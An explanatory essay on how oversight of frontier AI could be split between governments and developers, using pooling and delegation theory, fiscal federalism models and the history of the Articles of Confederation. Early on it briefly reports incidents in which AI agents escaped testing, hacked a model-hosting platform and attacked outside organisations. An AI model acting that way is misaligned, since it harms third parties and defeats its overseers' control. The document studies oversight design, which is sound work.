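# Dividing oversight of frontier AI among governments and developers: which powers to pool and which to keep

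## Which powers does oversight of frontier AI involve, and what does it mean to pool one?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. The set of frontier models therefore changes with each major release. A developer is a company or public body that trains such models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the present US administration, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Other American companies such as Meta, and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, also build frontier models.

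The effects of these models cross borders more easily than any one government's authority. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), then asked both American companies whether the breaches had affected anyone in Europe, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

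Whether governments should share oversight of frontier AI developers depends on what "oversight" includes. An oversight power is the authority to do one specific thing to a model or its developer, such as test the model or fine the developer. There are at least nine such powers, and they are used at different points in a model's life.

### From training to release

Suppose that an American company is training a large new model and means to sell it in the United States and Europe.

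Somebody has to decide whether the model counts as frontier, because the special duties apply only to frontier models. In the United States, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, gives this decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who designates "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A model that needed little computing to train but was very good at hacking could therefore fall under the order and outside the bill.

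Another power is setting the safety standards that the model must meet. Developers write much of the detail in their own safety policies. The EU imposes duties through its AI Act. The United States has no comprehensive federal law, and states have moved ahead without one, as Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) singles out California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among recent and pending state laws.

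Testing means running the model to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. The developer does most of this, though a national AI institute, a government body that tests advanced models, may do some too. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates models before deployment on a voluntary basis, according to the James Madison Institute. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the administration had no authority to make such vetting compulsory. The executive order, which came a month later, kept it voluntary, and developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. EU law is stricter. The developer of a very capable model must bring in outside experts to test it, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission can also evaluate models itself, according to Stan (2026),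 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Inspection covers a company's premises, logs and internal documents rather than the model itself. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Requesting documents is a mild form of inspection. No international body has a right to enter a developer's laboratory or data centre.

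If something goes wrong, the developer may have to report it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents have done, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Any reporting scheme has to be designed with this limit in mind, since a developer cannot report information it does not have.

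The holder of the power to approve a release is currently the hardest to identify. Under American law the developer decides, and section 3(c) of the executive order rules out reading its frontier-model provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. In practice, however, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners in June 2026 at the government's request, as the company confirmed in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The Commerce Department then reportedly approved the broad launch, which followed in July (Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch* cites a single unnamed source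 for the approval).

The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. OpenAI called it a short-term step. It is hard to say who is right about the permanent arrangement, because the administration finished its testing framework in August but still had not published it when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* in October. It was also unclear which models the framework covered.

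Stopping a model is a separate power from approving one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Because the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company switched the models off for every customer (Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). The government lifted the curbs less than three weeks later. The EU has a power written for this purpose, which lets it restrict a model's access to its market. Congress has not passed an equivalent, though *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one business group is asking for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

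The power to punish applies after a developer has broken the rules. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. In early December, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information.

The last power is holding the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so an order to stop it works well only while the developer has the sole copy. Developers normally keep the weights on their own or rented servers, but some publish them for anyone to download. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the unpublished American framework expressly does not restrict open models once they are released.

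In December 2026 the nine powers lay as follows in the two jurisdictions that matter most to the imaginary company.

| Power | Developer | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining which models count as frontier | May ask whether its model qualifies | NSA director, for "covered frontier models" | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Setting safety standards | Writes its own policies | Some states; no comprehensive federal law | Yes, under the AI Act |
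| Testing | Yes | CAISI and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Commission may evaluate; developer must use outside experts |
| Inspecting sites and records | Controls access | No AI-specific federal power; several states investigate | AI Office requests information |
| Receiving incident reports | Files them | Some states; no general federal duty | AI Office |
| Approving release | Decides, in law | No licensing power in law; reported approval of GPT-5.6 | No approval step before sale |
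| Stopping or recalling | May withdraw its own model | Commerce Department, through export controls | Commission may restrict market access |
| Punishing | Nobody but its own staff and users | States, under their own laws; federal criminal law for hacking | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Holding the weights | Yes; anyone, once published | No general claim | No general claim |

The EU column is the only one in which several states act through one authority. Nobody holds any of these powers for both sides of the Atlantic, let alone for China as well.

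### Pooling and delegation

Governments can exercise one of these powers together in two ways. They pool it when they decide together by an agreed rule and each gives up the right to decide that matter alone. They delegate it when they hand a task to a body that acts independently of them within a mandate. A joint power is one that governments have pooled, delegated or both.

*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) treats the two as independent dimensions of an organisation's authority, though they are easy to conflate, as scholars of the European Union long did. A member state that delegates risks the new body pursuing its own agenda, while one that pools risks being outvoted.

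Hooghe and Marks measured both by scoring the formal rules of 72 international organisations as of 2010. For delegation, they counted in how many of nine areas an organisation's secretariat can take the initiative, such as proposing policy, drafting the budget and starting action against a member that does not pay. For pooling, they looked at who takes the final decision in six areas: policy, the budget, non-payment, admission of members, suspension of members and changes to the constitution. They asked whether a majority can decide, whether the decision binds members, and whether it takes effect without domestic ratification. In each area, a binding majority vote that needs no ratification gets the full score, and unanimity gets zero. Both scales run from 0 to 1.

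Pooling and delegation are distinct, as the correlation of only 0.02 between their scores shows. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, decides by simple majority but gives its staff of about 300 little more than secretarial work. In the Andean Community, a bloc of South American states, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, but the members have kept their vetoes.

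Hooghe and Marks expected a large membership to raise both the pooling and delegation scores, and a broad mandate to raise delegation but lower pooling. With more members, there are more vetoes and so more chances of deadlock, which gives states a reason to accept majority voting. Each government also finds it harder to learn what all the others want, which makes an independent secretariat more useful. A broad mandate encourages delegation too, because it complicates bargaining. But it also touches more of domestic politics, and a government that fears trouble at home will hold on to its veto.

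The data fit these expectations. Other things equal, an organisation with three to six members typically requires unanimity in all six areas, while one with global membership does not require it in at least two or three. A single-task organisation does not require unanimity in three or four areas, compared with only one area for an organisation that covers 20 policies. But the broader organisation's secretariat can typically set the agenda in four or five of the nine areas, compared with one or two for the single-task organisation. Organisations with one dominant member also delegate less, which is discouraging for frontier AI because American companies lead the field.

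This seems to carry over to AI only in part. The model accounts for about 63% of the variation in pooling but only 19% of that in delegation (adjusted R²), so it is a better guide to voting rules than to the strength of secretariats. It also measures agenda-setting, and none of the 72 secretariats takes the final decision on policy or the budget. The scores do not capture the more hands-on work that would make up much of what a joint AI body might do, such as running tests or reading logs. The warning about breadth does seem to apply to AI. States may accept majority votes in a body with one narrow technical job but refuse them in a body responsible for AI in general.

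The G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, is the nearest AI case of pooling without delegation. In 2023 its governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI but set up no agency to enforce it. In *Soft Pooling*, Abbott and Biersteker (2024) use the title phrase for decisions of this type, which states reach by consensus under a rotating chair and which bind them politically but not legally. Consensus scores zero on Hooghe and Marks's scale, so this is pooling only in a weak sense. In a full-strength case, a group of governments would set the threshold for frontier models by simple majority, the vote would bind every member without ratification at home, and each member would then apply the threshold itself. Governments have not set up such a group.

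CAISI's voluntary testing is a fair but imperfect example of delegation without pooling, with the developers as the members. Anthropic and OpenAI let the same outside body examine their models, and neither votes on the other's releases. The example is imperfect because CAISI belongs to one government and the developers did not create it. States would do the equivalent if several governments sent models to one shared institute and then decided separately what to do about the results.

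A state can enter either arrangement without giving up its sovereignty. *International Authority* (2017), the opening chapter of a book that extends the measure to 76 organisations from 1950 to 2010, counts an organisation as having authority over its members even if they keep the legal right to leave.

### Retained and concurrent powers

A retained power is one that each member continues to exercise alone. A concurrent power is one that both the joint body and the members may exercise, with a rule for resolving conflicts.

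People mostly fight over the rule for conflicts, as the two versions of the FRONTIER Act illustrate. The bill as introduced would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. This is preemption, the displacement of member-state law by the law of the union. In November one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed that federal law displace only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal law would then be a common minimum, a joint standard that every member must meet and any member may exceed. Somebody would still have to judge which of two laws is more protective.

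Two authorities can work on the same case without having a concurrent power. Virkkunen said several American states were also looking into the agents' escapes. But there is no rule for what happens if Brussels and a state attorney general reach opposite conclusions about the same company, so each is using a power it has retained.

No single body oversaw Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had tested the model, reportedly with the government's help in looking for security flaws, and had decided to release it. The Commerce Department stopped it, though Anthropic held the weights throughout. The European Commission could not yet fine anyone, because its enforcement powers began only in August. European customers lost the model through an American order on which no European government had a vote.

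## How can one tell whether a power is better held jointly?

Economists first met this question when studying federal states, where they asked which services a central government should provide and which it should leave to provinces or towns. Wallace Oates gave the standard answer, his decentralisation theorem, in 1972. As restated in *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (Lipatov and Weichenrieder, 2016), the theorem is that local provision is at least as good as central provision if there are no economies of scale and no spillovers, which are effects of one member's decision on the others.

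The theorem assumes that a central government applies the same policy everywhere. If places want different things, a single policy suits some of them badly, while local governments can each choose what fits. Local choice loses nothing even if every place wants the same policy, since they can all choose it. *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes federal structures as a balance between two inefficiencies, the excessive uniformity imposed by the centre and local governments' neglect of how their choices affect their neighbours.

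Neither of Oates's conditions holds for all of frontier AI oversight. There are spillovers, because a dangerous model released under lax rules in one country can harm people in another. There are also economies of scale, because a test of a model's hacking ability costs much the same whether one government reads the results or thirty do. The theorem is still a useful starting point, since it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to move a power to a higher level of government. Thirty years later Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, warned against treating the issue as a simple choice between centralisation and decentralisation, which is a good reason to consider the oversight powers one at a time.

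### Spillovers against preferences

Alesina, Angeloni and Etro (2005), in *International Unions*, carried Oates's reasoning over to countries that decide whether to join a union at all. In their model, a resident of country *i* receives

y − gᵢ + αᵢ H(gᵢ + β × the sum of the other members' g).

Here y is income and g is a country's effort, meaning what it spends on a public good such as defence. H turns the total effort into a benefit, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. The number α is how much the country values the good, and it is the only thing that differs between countries. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the share of a partner's effort that benefits the country.

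A country acting alone spends on a shared good until another unit would cost its own residents more than it brings them. It ignores the benefit to its partners, so the countries together spend too little. In principle a union could fix this by setting a different spending level for each member, but it would have to know how much each one values the good, and no outsider can verify that. Alesina and colleagues therefore start with a "rigid" union, which sets one level for all members by majority vote. The level that the median country prefers wins. Each member gains from its partners' extra spending, and loses to the extent that its own preferences differ from the median country's.

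A constructed example with two countries shows how the gain and the loss compare. The numbers are invented for the purpose and do not come from data. Each country chooses a strictness s for its AI rules, and its payoff is

a(s + b × the other's s) − s²/2.

The last term is the cost of strictness, which rises faster as the rules tighten. The laxer country has a = 1 and the stricter one a = 3. The spillover is b.

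Acting alone, each country does best by setting s equal to its own a, so the strictness levels are 1 and 3. Without spillovers (b = 0) the payoffs are 0.5 and 4.5, a total of 5. The best uniform rule, s = 2, would give a total of only 4, which illustrates Oates's theorem.

Now let half of each country's strictness benefit the other, so that b = 0.5. The laxer country, acting alone, gets 1 × (1 + 1.5) − 0.5 = 2. The table compares separate action with two joint arrangements, each set at the level that gives the largest total.

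| Arrangement | Strictness (laxer, stricter) | Laxer country's payoff | Stricter country's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 1 and 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| One uniform rule | 3 and 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Common minimum of 2.5 | 2.5 and 3 | 0.875 | 8.25 | 9.125 |

Joint decision now gives the higher total, but only because the spillover is large enough. For any b, separate action gives a total of 5 + 6b, while the best uniform rule gives 4(1 + b)². The uniform rule gives more only when 4b² + 2b − 1 is positive, which means b must be above about 0.31. Below that level, separate action is better even when there is some spillover.

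The common minimum does better. It raises the total at any positive b, because the stricter country keeps the rule it would have chosen alone and the laxer one tightens only as far as the benefit to both justifies. So in this example, the existence of a spillover is enough to justify some common minimum, but not identical rules.

The laxer country's payoff falls by 2 under the uniform rule and by 1.125 under the minimum, so it has no reason to agree to either unless somebody makes up the loss. The stricter country gains 3 and 2.25 respectively, which is enough to do so. A government that leads in AI could offer access to its models or help with testing instead of money.

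In their original model, Alesina and colleagues assume that only members of the union receive the spillovers, whereas in this example everybody does, as everybody would if another country's models became safer. If a country outside the arrangement got nothing from its neighbour, the laxer country's payoff on its own would be 0.5. It would then accept the common minimum without any payment, because that would give it 0.875, but it would still refuse the uniform rule. Benefits reserved for members can therefore help persuade reluctant governments to join. A joint body can offer its test results on those terms, but countries that stay out will still benefit when a model already in use around the world is made safer.

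Larger spillovers generally favour joint decision, but *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that a larger spillover can sometimes narrow the advantage of centralising. This can happen when members acting alone already spend more than a central government would, because each benefits more from its neighbours' spending as the spillover grows.

Spillovers can also be negative, as Alesina, Angeloni and Etro noted in *The Political Economy of International Unions* (2001), which presents an earlier version of their model. A government that cuts foreign customers off from an AI model, as the United States did with Fable 5, may cause harm abroad that it does not take into account. Governments acting alone may then use a power too much rather than too little. The argument for deciding together still holds, but the joint decision would be more lenient.

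### Why a short list of common policies attracts more members

With many countries and many policies, who joins also matters. Alesina and colleagues find that a union's members have neighbouring preferences, and that larger spillovers allow a larger union. Members voting on a single newcomer admit it only if it hardly moves the median preference. This is awkward for AI because the governments most willing to share a power are likely to be those that already agree, while much of the risk may come from countries that do not.

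The number of common policies also affects which countries join. The median country is happy to centralise everything, because the union will set each policy at the level that country likes best. Countries further from the median want fewer common policies, because each one adds a rule they dislike. If the founders leave the union's list of tasks open, the majority will extend the union's powers once it exists. Countries far from the median expect this and stay out from the beginning.

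This is the bias towards too much centralisation. Economists call it a time-inconsistency problem because the members would have done better to promise restraint, but once the union has formed, the majority no longer wants to keep the promise. The model's remedy is to vote first on a closed list of common policies, starting with those that have the largest spillovers, and only then on how strict each should be. A union founded this way has at least as many members as one with an open list and no more common policies, and a majority of its members prefer it.

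The real-world evidence for this prediction is weaker than the mathematics. Alesina and colleagues had the EU in mind, and they conceded that the many countries applying to join seemed to contradict them. In support, they cited the EU's falling popularity and the trouble over its proposed constitution. The model also gives every country the same size and one vote, which fits frontier AI badly because the leading developers are American. Still, the prediction agrees with Hooghe and Marks's finding that states accept majority voting more readily in organisations with a single task.

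When members vote on a common minimum, the majority might not choose the best one, which in the two-country example above was 2.5. If we add a middle country with a = 2, lower b to 0.25 and let the three vote, the middle country has the deciding vote. It picks s = 3 under a uniform rule but only 2.5 under a common minimum, because the strictest country will stay at 3 anyway and a higher minimum would gain the middle country extra effort from only the laxest. The strictest country's payoff is 8.25 under the common minimum, compared with 9 under the uniform rule.

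Alesina and colleagues call this "free riding by voting". In their model, too, the countries that care most about a public good are the only ones that may oppose minimum standards. They find that the problem is smaller if members choose their own policies first and the union then adds to them. For AI, that would mean letting strict governments legislate before setting the joint minimum standard.

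The union can also let each member choose its own level of effort and subsidise that effort in proportion to the benefit for the others. Each member can then arrive at the right level by itself. But a majority will vote for the right subsidy only if the median country's preferences are close to the average, and the laxest or strictest members may reject any other subsidy.

### Which parts of AI governance have the strongest case?

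Applying this test to AI requires knowing how large the spillovers are and how far governments' preferences differ. Nobody has measured b for a safety test or an incident report, so the closest available substitute is a structured judgement.

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) assesses nine policy areas by four factors that give states a reason to cooperate. The first is cross-border externalities, or spillovers. The second is regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move to avoid strict rules. The third is uneven capacity, since some governments lack the people and equipment to oversee AI. The fourth is interoperability, the need for national rules to work together so that companies do not face contradictory demands.

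They found strong benefits from internationalising five areas:

- oversight of compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips on which developers train and run models;
- content provenance, which means tracing whether and how AI produced a text or image;
- model evaluations;
- incident monitoring;
- risk management protocols.

The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, training data provenance, chip distribution and bias reduction. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that took part in the work, concluded that governments should handle these four nationally or with less international involvement.

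These are the researchers' judgements of the expected benefits, not measurements of how joint regimes have performed. All four factors are reasons to cooperate. Dennis and colleagues do say that cooperation is complex and costly, but they do not include differing preferences among the factors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by independent experts, lists the same four problems and also covers the costs. International coordination limits sovereignty, leaves governments less room to try different rules, and can involve long negotiations between countries with different values.

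The four factors also call for different remedies, and only some of these involve giving up a power. To improve interoperability, governments could align their definitions and risk categories or recognise each other's regulatory approaches, as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, suggests in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. A government can do either and still decide every case itself. A shared institute that tests models for governments without their own experts would address uneven capacity, and would require delegation but hardly any pooling.

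Arbitrage and spillovers are harder to deal with this way. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes arbitrage as a sequence in which a government regulates, companies comply or look for a way around the rules, and the government then tolerates some evasion or tries to extend its rules across borders. A common minimum standard would leave companies with fewer places to go. The ITU's *AI Governance Day* makes this case for compute providers, arguing that cooperation lowers the risk of providers and developers moving to countries with less oversight. It is uncertain how many would move, and companies can easily threaten to do so.

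Dennis and colleagues' nine areas also only partly overlap with the oversight powers. Risk management protocols correspond to setting standards, model evaluations to testing, and incident monitoring to reporting. None of the areas covers approving a release, stopping a model, punishing a developer or holding the weights. Governments are most likely to disagree over these powers, so the strong results for evaluations and monitoring should not be assumed to apply to them.

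Governments' AI rules suggest that their preferences differ a good deal. Forty-seven governments have endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. An analysis in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, compared 11 comprehensive AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and coded 70 requirements that put those principles into practice. Governments prioritized the principles differently and wrote different requirements even for the same principle.

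Governments with different rules can still share the same aims. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) argues that different institutions can achieve similar outcomes, citing the EU, which relies on legal compliance to reduce bias, and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, which uses voluntary standards and notices to users. If so, governments' preferences may be closer than their laws suggest, and they could agree on a result without agreeing on how to reach it. I would give this argument less weight for frontier AI, where a voluntary standard and a legal duty may have very different effects on a developer that does not want to comply.

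### Slow, brittle and hard to join

A power can pass the economic test and still end up in a body that uses it badly. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked to the history of trade, climate and other international regimes for what goes wrong. (Maas later worked on the study by Dennis and colleagues as well.)

Central bodies take a long time to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be relatively slow, because talks over new technologies take longer when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than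 governments. Both are true of frontier AI. By contrast, the United States, acting alone, stopped Fable 5 and allowed it back within three weeks.

A central body may be brittle. Lobbyists have only one institution to win over, and stable procedures are hard to change when the problem changes. A public failure could also discredit later, better proposals. Cihon and colleagues do not think that brittleness is unavoidable, and they suggest sunset clauses, regular renegotiation and a design that lets members add parts over time. They also admit that splitting the work among many small forums can make capture easier, because powerful actors can send people to all of them while weaker ones cannot.

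It is also difficult for an agreement to have both many members and strict obligations. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change left out most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway. Alesina and colleagues reach a similar result, but in their model countries stay out because the union covers too many policies, while Cihon and colleagues are concerned with how much an agreement demands on each policy. Splitting an agreement into separate treaties may help with both problems, since a major power could then sign the parts it can accept.

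Leaving powers scattered also has drawbacks. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of the chemicals it restricted. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, so they became a serious problem for the climate treaties, and it took decades to amend the protocol. In AI, separate bodies would also have to compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

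Cihon and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the trade-offs, so they cannot show how often central bodies fail. They also wrote before any government had a law on frontier models, and they had in mind everything from autonomous weapons to driverless cars. Their warning applies most to a single organisation for all of AI, and less to a small body with one task and an expiry date. They thought that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be worthwhile.

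### The value of deciding for oneself

The only reason given so far for keeping a power at home is that it produces better results there. Many people would say that a community should govern itself even when somebody else would govern it slightly better. Subsidiarity, the principle that a higher level acts only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough, allows for both reasons. EU law contains a version of it.

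The political philosopher Andreas Føllesdal distinguishes two strands of subsidiarity, as Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Under the first, authority belongs at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. Under the second, which is based on self-determination, local government has value in itself because it lets people decide matters that mainly affect them. On this second view, a government may reasonably keep a power even if a joint body would be more efficient.

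The worked example leaves out the value of self-government, and a small amount would be enough to change the answer. At b = 0.5, the common minimum raises the two countries' total by 1.125. If the laxer country values setting its own rule at more than that, the minimum leaves the two worse off overall. A uniform rule does worse still, because it raises the total by only 1 and takes the choice away from both countries. Some philosophers would object to measuring self-government and safety on the same scale. Even so, anyone who values self-government has a further reason to prefer a common minimum to a uniform rule.

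However, the argument from self-government applies only to decisions that "mainly affect" the people making them. A country's decision about how to use AI in its own hospitals mostly affects its own people. But when it decides whether a model with dangerous hacking skills can be sold worldwide, most of the people at risk have no vote there. The larger the spillover, the more a decision made alone looks like one community governing others rather than itself. So spillovers weaken the case for retaining a power on two grounds, efficiency and self-government.

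Rost draws three conditions from subsidiarity for the authority that a superintelligent AI might one day hold, and they apply just as well to a joint body of governments. Lower levels must have shown that they cannot do the job, the power handed up must be in proportion to that inability, and something must stop that power from growing. The last condition is close to the closed list that Alesina and colleagues recommend. The first must be met separately for each power. For example, a small state that cannot hire enough experts to test a frontier model has good reason to share the testing, but it may be able to fine the developer by itself.

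## How have federations and confederations divided authority?

The thirteen American states twice divided powers between themselves and a central government between 1777 and 1787. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, they formed a confederation, a union whose central body acts mainly through the member states and depends on them to comply. The Constitution of 1787 turned it into a federation, whose central government has its own powers and acts directly on people and firms. The European Union lies between the two. Much of its law binds companies directly, but it relies on its 27 member states to carry out most EU law.

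| | Articles of Confederation | US Constitution | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the centre may do | War, treaties, the value of coins, post between states | A longer list that includes taxes and trade between states | Whatever the treaties confer |
| How it decides | One vote per state; nine of thirteen on major matters | Majorities in two chambers, subject to the president's veto | Usually 55% of states with 65% of the population, plus the European Parliament; unanimity on tax and foreign policy |
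| Whom it can command | States | Persons and firms | States, persons and firms |
| Who pays | States, on request | Taxpayers | Mostly states, under a legal duty |
| How its founding law changes | Congress and all thirteen legislatures | Two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states | All 27 states |

### The Articles of Confederation

The Articles of Confederation gave Congress substantial formal powers. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Congress alone could make treaties and, with narrow exceptions, decide on war and peace. Nine states could commit the other four to a war, which is considerable pooling by Hooghe and Marks's standard. Article XIII required every state to abide by Congress's decisions.

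But Congress could not tax anyone. It estimated what it needed and divided the sum among the states in proportion to the value of their land. Each state legislature then had to raise its share through its own taxes. Congress called these demands requisitions.

The states consistently paid less than Congress requested, but the shortfall varied considerably. The wartime figures below come from Woźniakowski (2016), in *Towards Fiscalization of the European Union*. The figures for 1782 to 1786 come from a letter from Congress's Board of Treasury to the state governors, reproduced by the archive Documenting the American South. The figures for the last requisition before the Constitution come from Johnson (2005), in *The Rise of the Righteous Anger*.

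| Requisitions | Congress asked for | States paid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1777 to October 1779 | $95 million | $54.7 million | 58% |
| August 1780 to March 1781 | $10.6 million | $1.6 million | 15% |
| September 1782 to June 1786 | about $8.2 million | $3.45 million | 42% |
| August 1786 | $3.8 million | $663 | almost nothing |

The earliest requisitions came before the Articles took effect, but Congress had no power to tax then either. Those requisitions were also in paper money that was losing value fast, so 58% probably overstates the states' compliance. For the years after 1782, the Board reported a total demand of $11.98 million, which would make the share paid only 29%. That total appears to include the requisition of August 1786, while the payments run only to June, so the table counts the last requisition separately. Other estimates differ. The magazine Financial History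 (2017) puts compliance at roughly half in 1781 and 1782, and Financial History (2015) gives 2% for the last requisition, perhaps because it counts later payments.

From January 1784 to June 1786, the Treasury had only $39,032 left for its debts in coin after paying for the civil government. The Board could do little except assign blame. In another letter in Documenting the American South, it warned North Carolina's governor that his state was so far behind that it would share responsibility for any collapse of the Union.

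Congress tried to get an income of its own. In February 1781 it asked for the power to levy a 5% duty on imports, which required the consent of every state. Rhode Island refused, partly because the duty had no time limit and the collectors would answer only to Congress. By December 1782 the request had failed (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties*, 2024). The next year Congress proposed a duty that would last 25 years, be collected by state officers, and pay only the interest on the national debt. By 1786 every state but New York had agreed, and New York's refusal blocked it.

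At the end of the Revolutionary War, the states were more able to raise money but less willing to give it to Congress, according to *The History of State Compliance* (Dougherty, 2000), so poverty does not explain the missing money. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2016) used requisitions for troops to compare two explanations from the period. Federalists, who supported the Constitution, believed that states contributed when the army protected their own interests, while Anti-Federalists, who opposed it, believed that states contributed out of duty to the Union. With one caveat, the data fitted the Federalist explanation better.

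Some states also had grievances. New Jersey rejected one requisition outright because its people already paid import duties on goods that came through New York and Philadelphia. Neighbouring states were taxing New Jersey's residents, an example of Oates's spillovers, and Congress had no power to stop them.

### Hamilton's case against commanding states

The best-known explanation of these failures is Alexander Hamilton's newspaper essay of December 1787, *No. 15. The Insufficiency of the Present Confederation to Preserve the Union*. Hamilton had served on the committee behind the 1783 proposal and was now trying to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution.

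Hamilton argued that a law without a penalty is only advice. A government can impose a penalty through its courts or by military force. A court can punish a person, but only an army can enforce a judgment against a state that ignores it. A union that addresses its laws to states must therefore either fight its members or let them do as they like. Congress's requisitions were binding in theory but "mere recommendations" in practice.

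Hamilton doubted that common interest would solve the problem, because each state government would reconsider every measure for itself, knowing little about the Union's needs and caring more about local ones. Some states would pay less than others, and those paying more would ask why they should pay more than their share, then stop too. His remedy was to let the Union act on individual citizens.

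He wrote that independent nations could sensibly make a treaty for defined purposes if it settled the details in advance and left nothing to later discretion, though it would still depend on good faith. He objected to a central body that keeps issuing new orders but can address them only to governments. His criticism would apply only in part to a treaty with a fixed list of duties for AI, but in full to a council that regularly sent its members new safety requirements and had no authority over developers.

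### The Constitution of 1787

The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 adopted Hamilton's remedy. Article I, section 8 of the Constitution lists what Congress may do, such as levy taxes, regulate trade among the states and raise armies. These are its enumerated powers. Congress can tax an importer and a federal court can punish him if he does not pay, without any help from his state. Section 10 forbids the states to do certain things, including coining money and making treaties. Where federal and state law conflict, valid federal law prevails, and state judges must apply it. (The current fight over preemption of state AI laws is about how far Congress should use this rule.)

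The Tenth Amendment, ratified in 1791, reserves all other powers to the states or the people. Under the Articles of Confederation, each state had kept every power that it had not "expressly" delegated, but the amendment omits "expressly". In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court cited the omission when it upheld Congress's right to create a national bank, even though the Constitution's list of Congress's powers does not mention one.

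The new government no longer had to ask the states for money. Woźniakowski reports that import duties, the tax that Rhode Island and New York had blocked, supplied more than 90% of federal revenue until the Civil War. The national debt had traded at deep discounts, and in *United States then, Europe now*, Sargent (2011) credits the transfer of tariffs to the federal government with solving the fiscal crisis.

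The federal government still sometimes needed force to exercise its direct authority over citizens. In the 1790s it put down an armed protest against its tax on spirits. Because it was confronting individual taxpayers rather than a state government, the episode did not become a war between members of the Union.

The Supreme Court has since limited the federal government's power to command the states. In *New York v. United States* (1992) and *Printz v. United States* (1997), it held that Congress cannot order a state to pass a law or make state officers run a federal programme. Congress can offer the states money to do so or use federal officials instead.

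Even the founding of the federation depended on avoiding the amendment rule in the Articles of Confederation, which required the consent of all thirteen state legislatures for any change. The Constitution instead took effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it. Rhode Island did not ratify until 1790.

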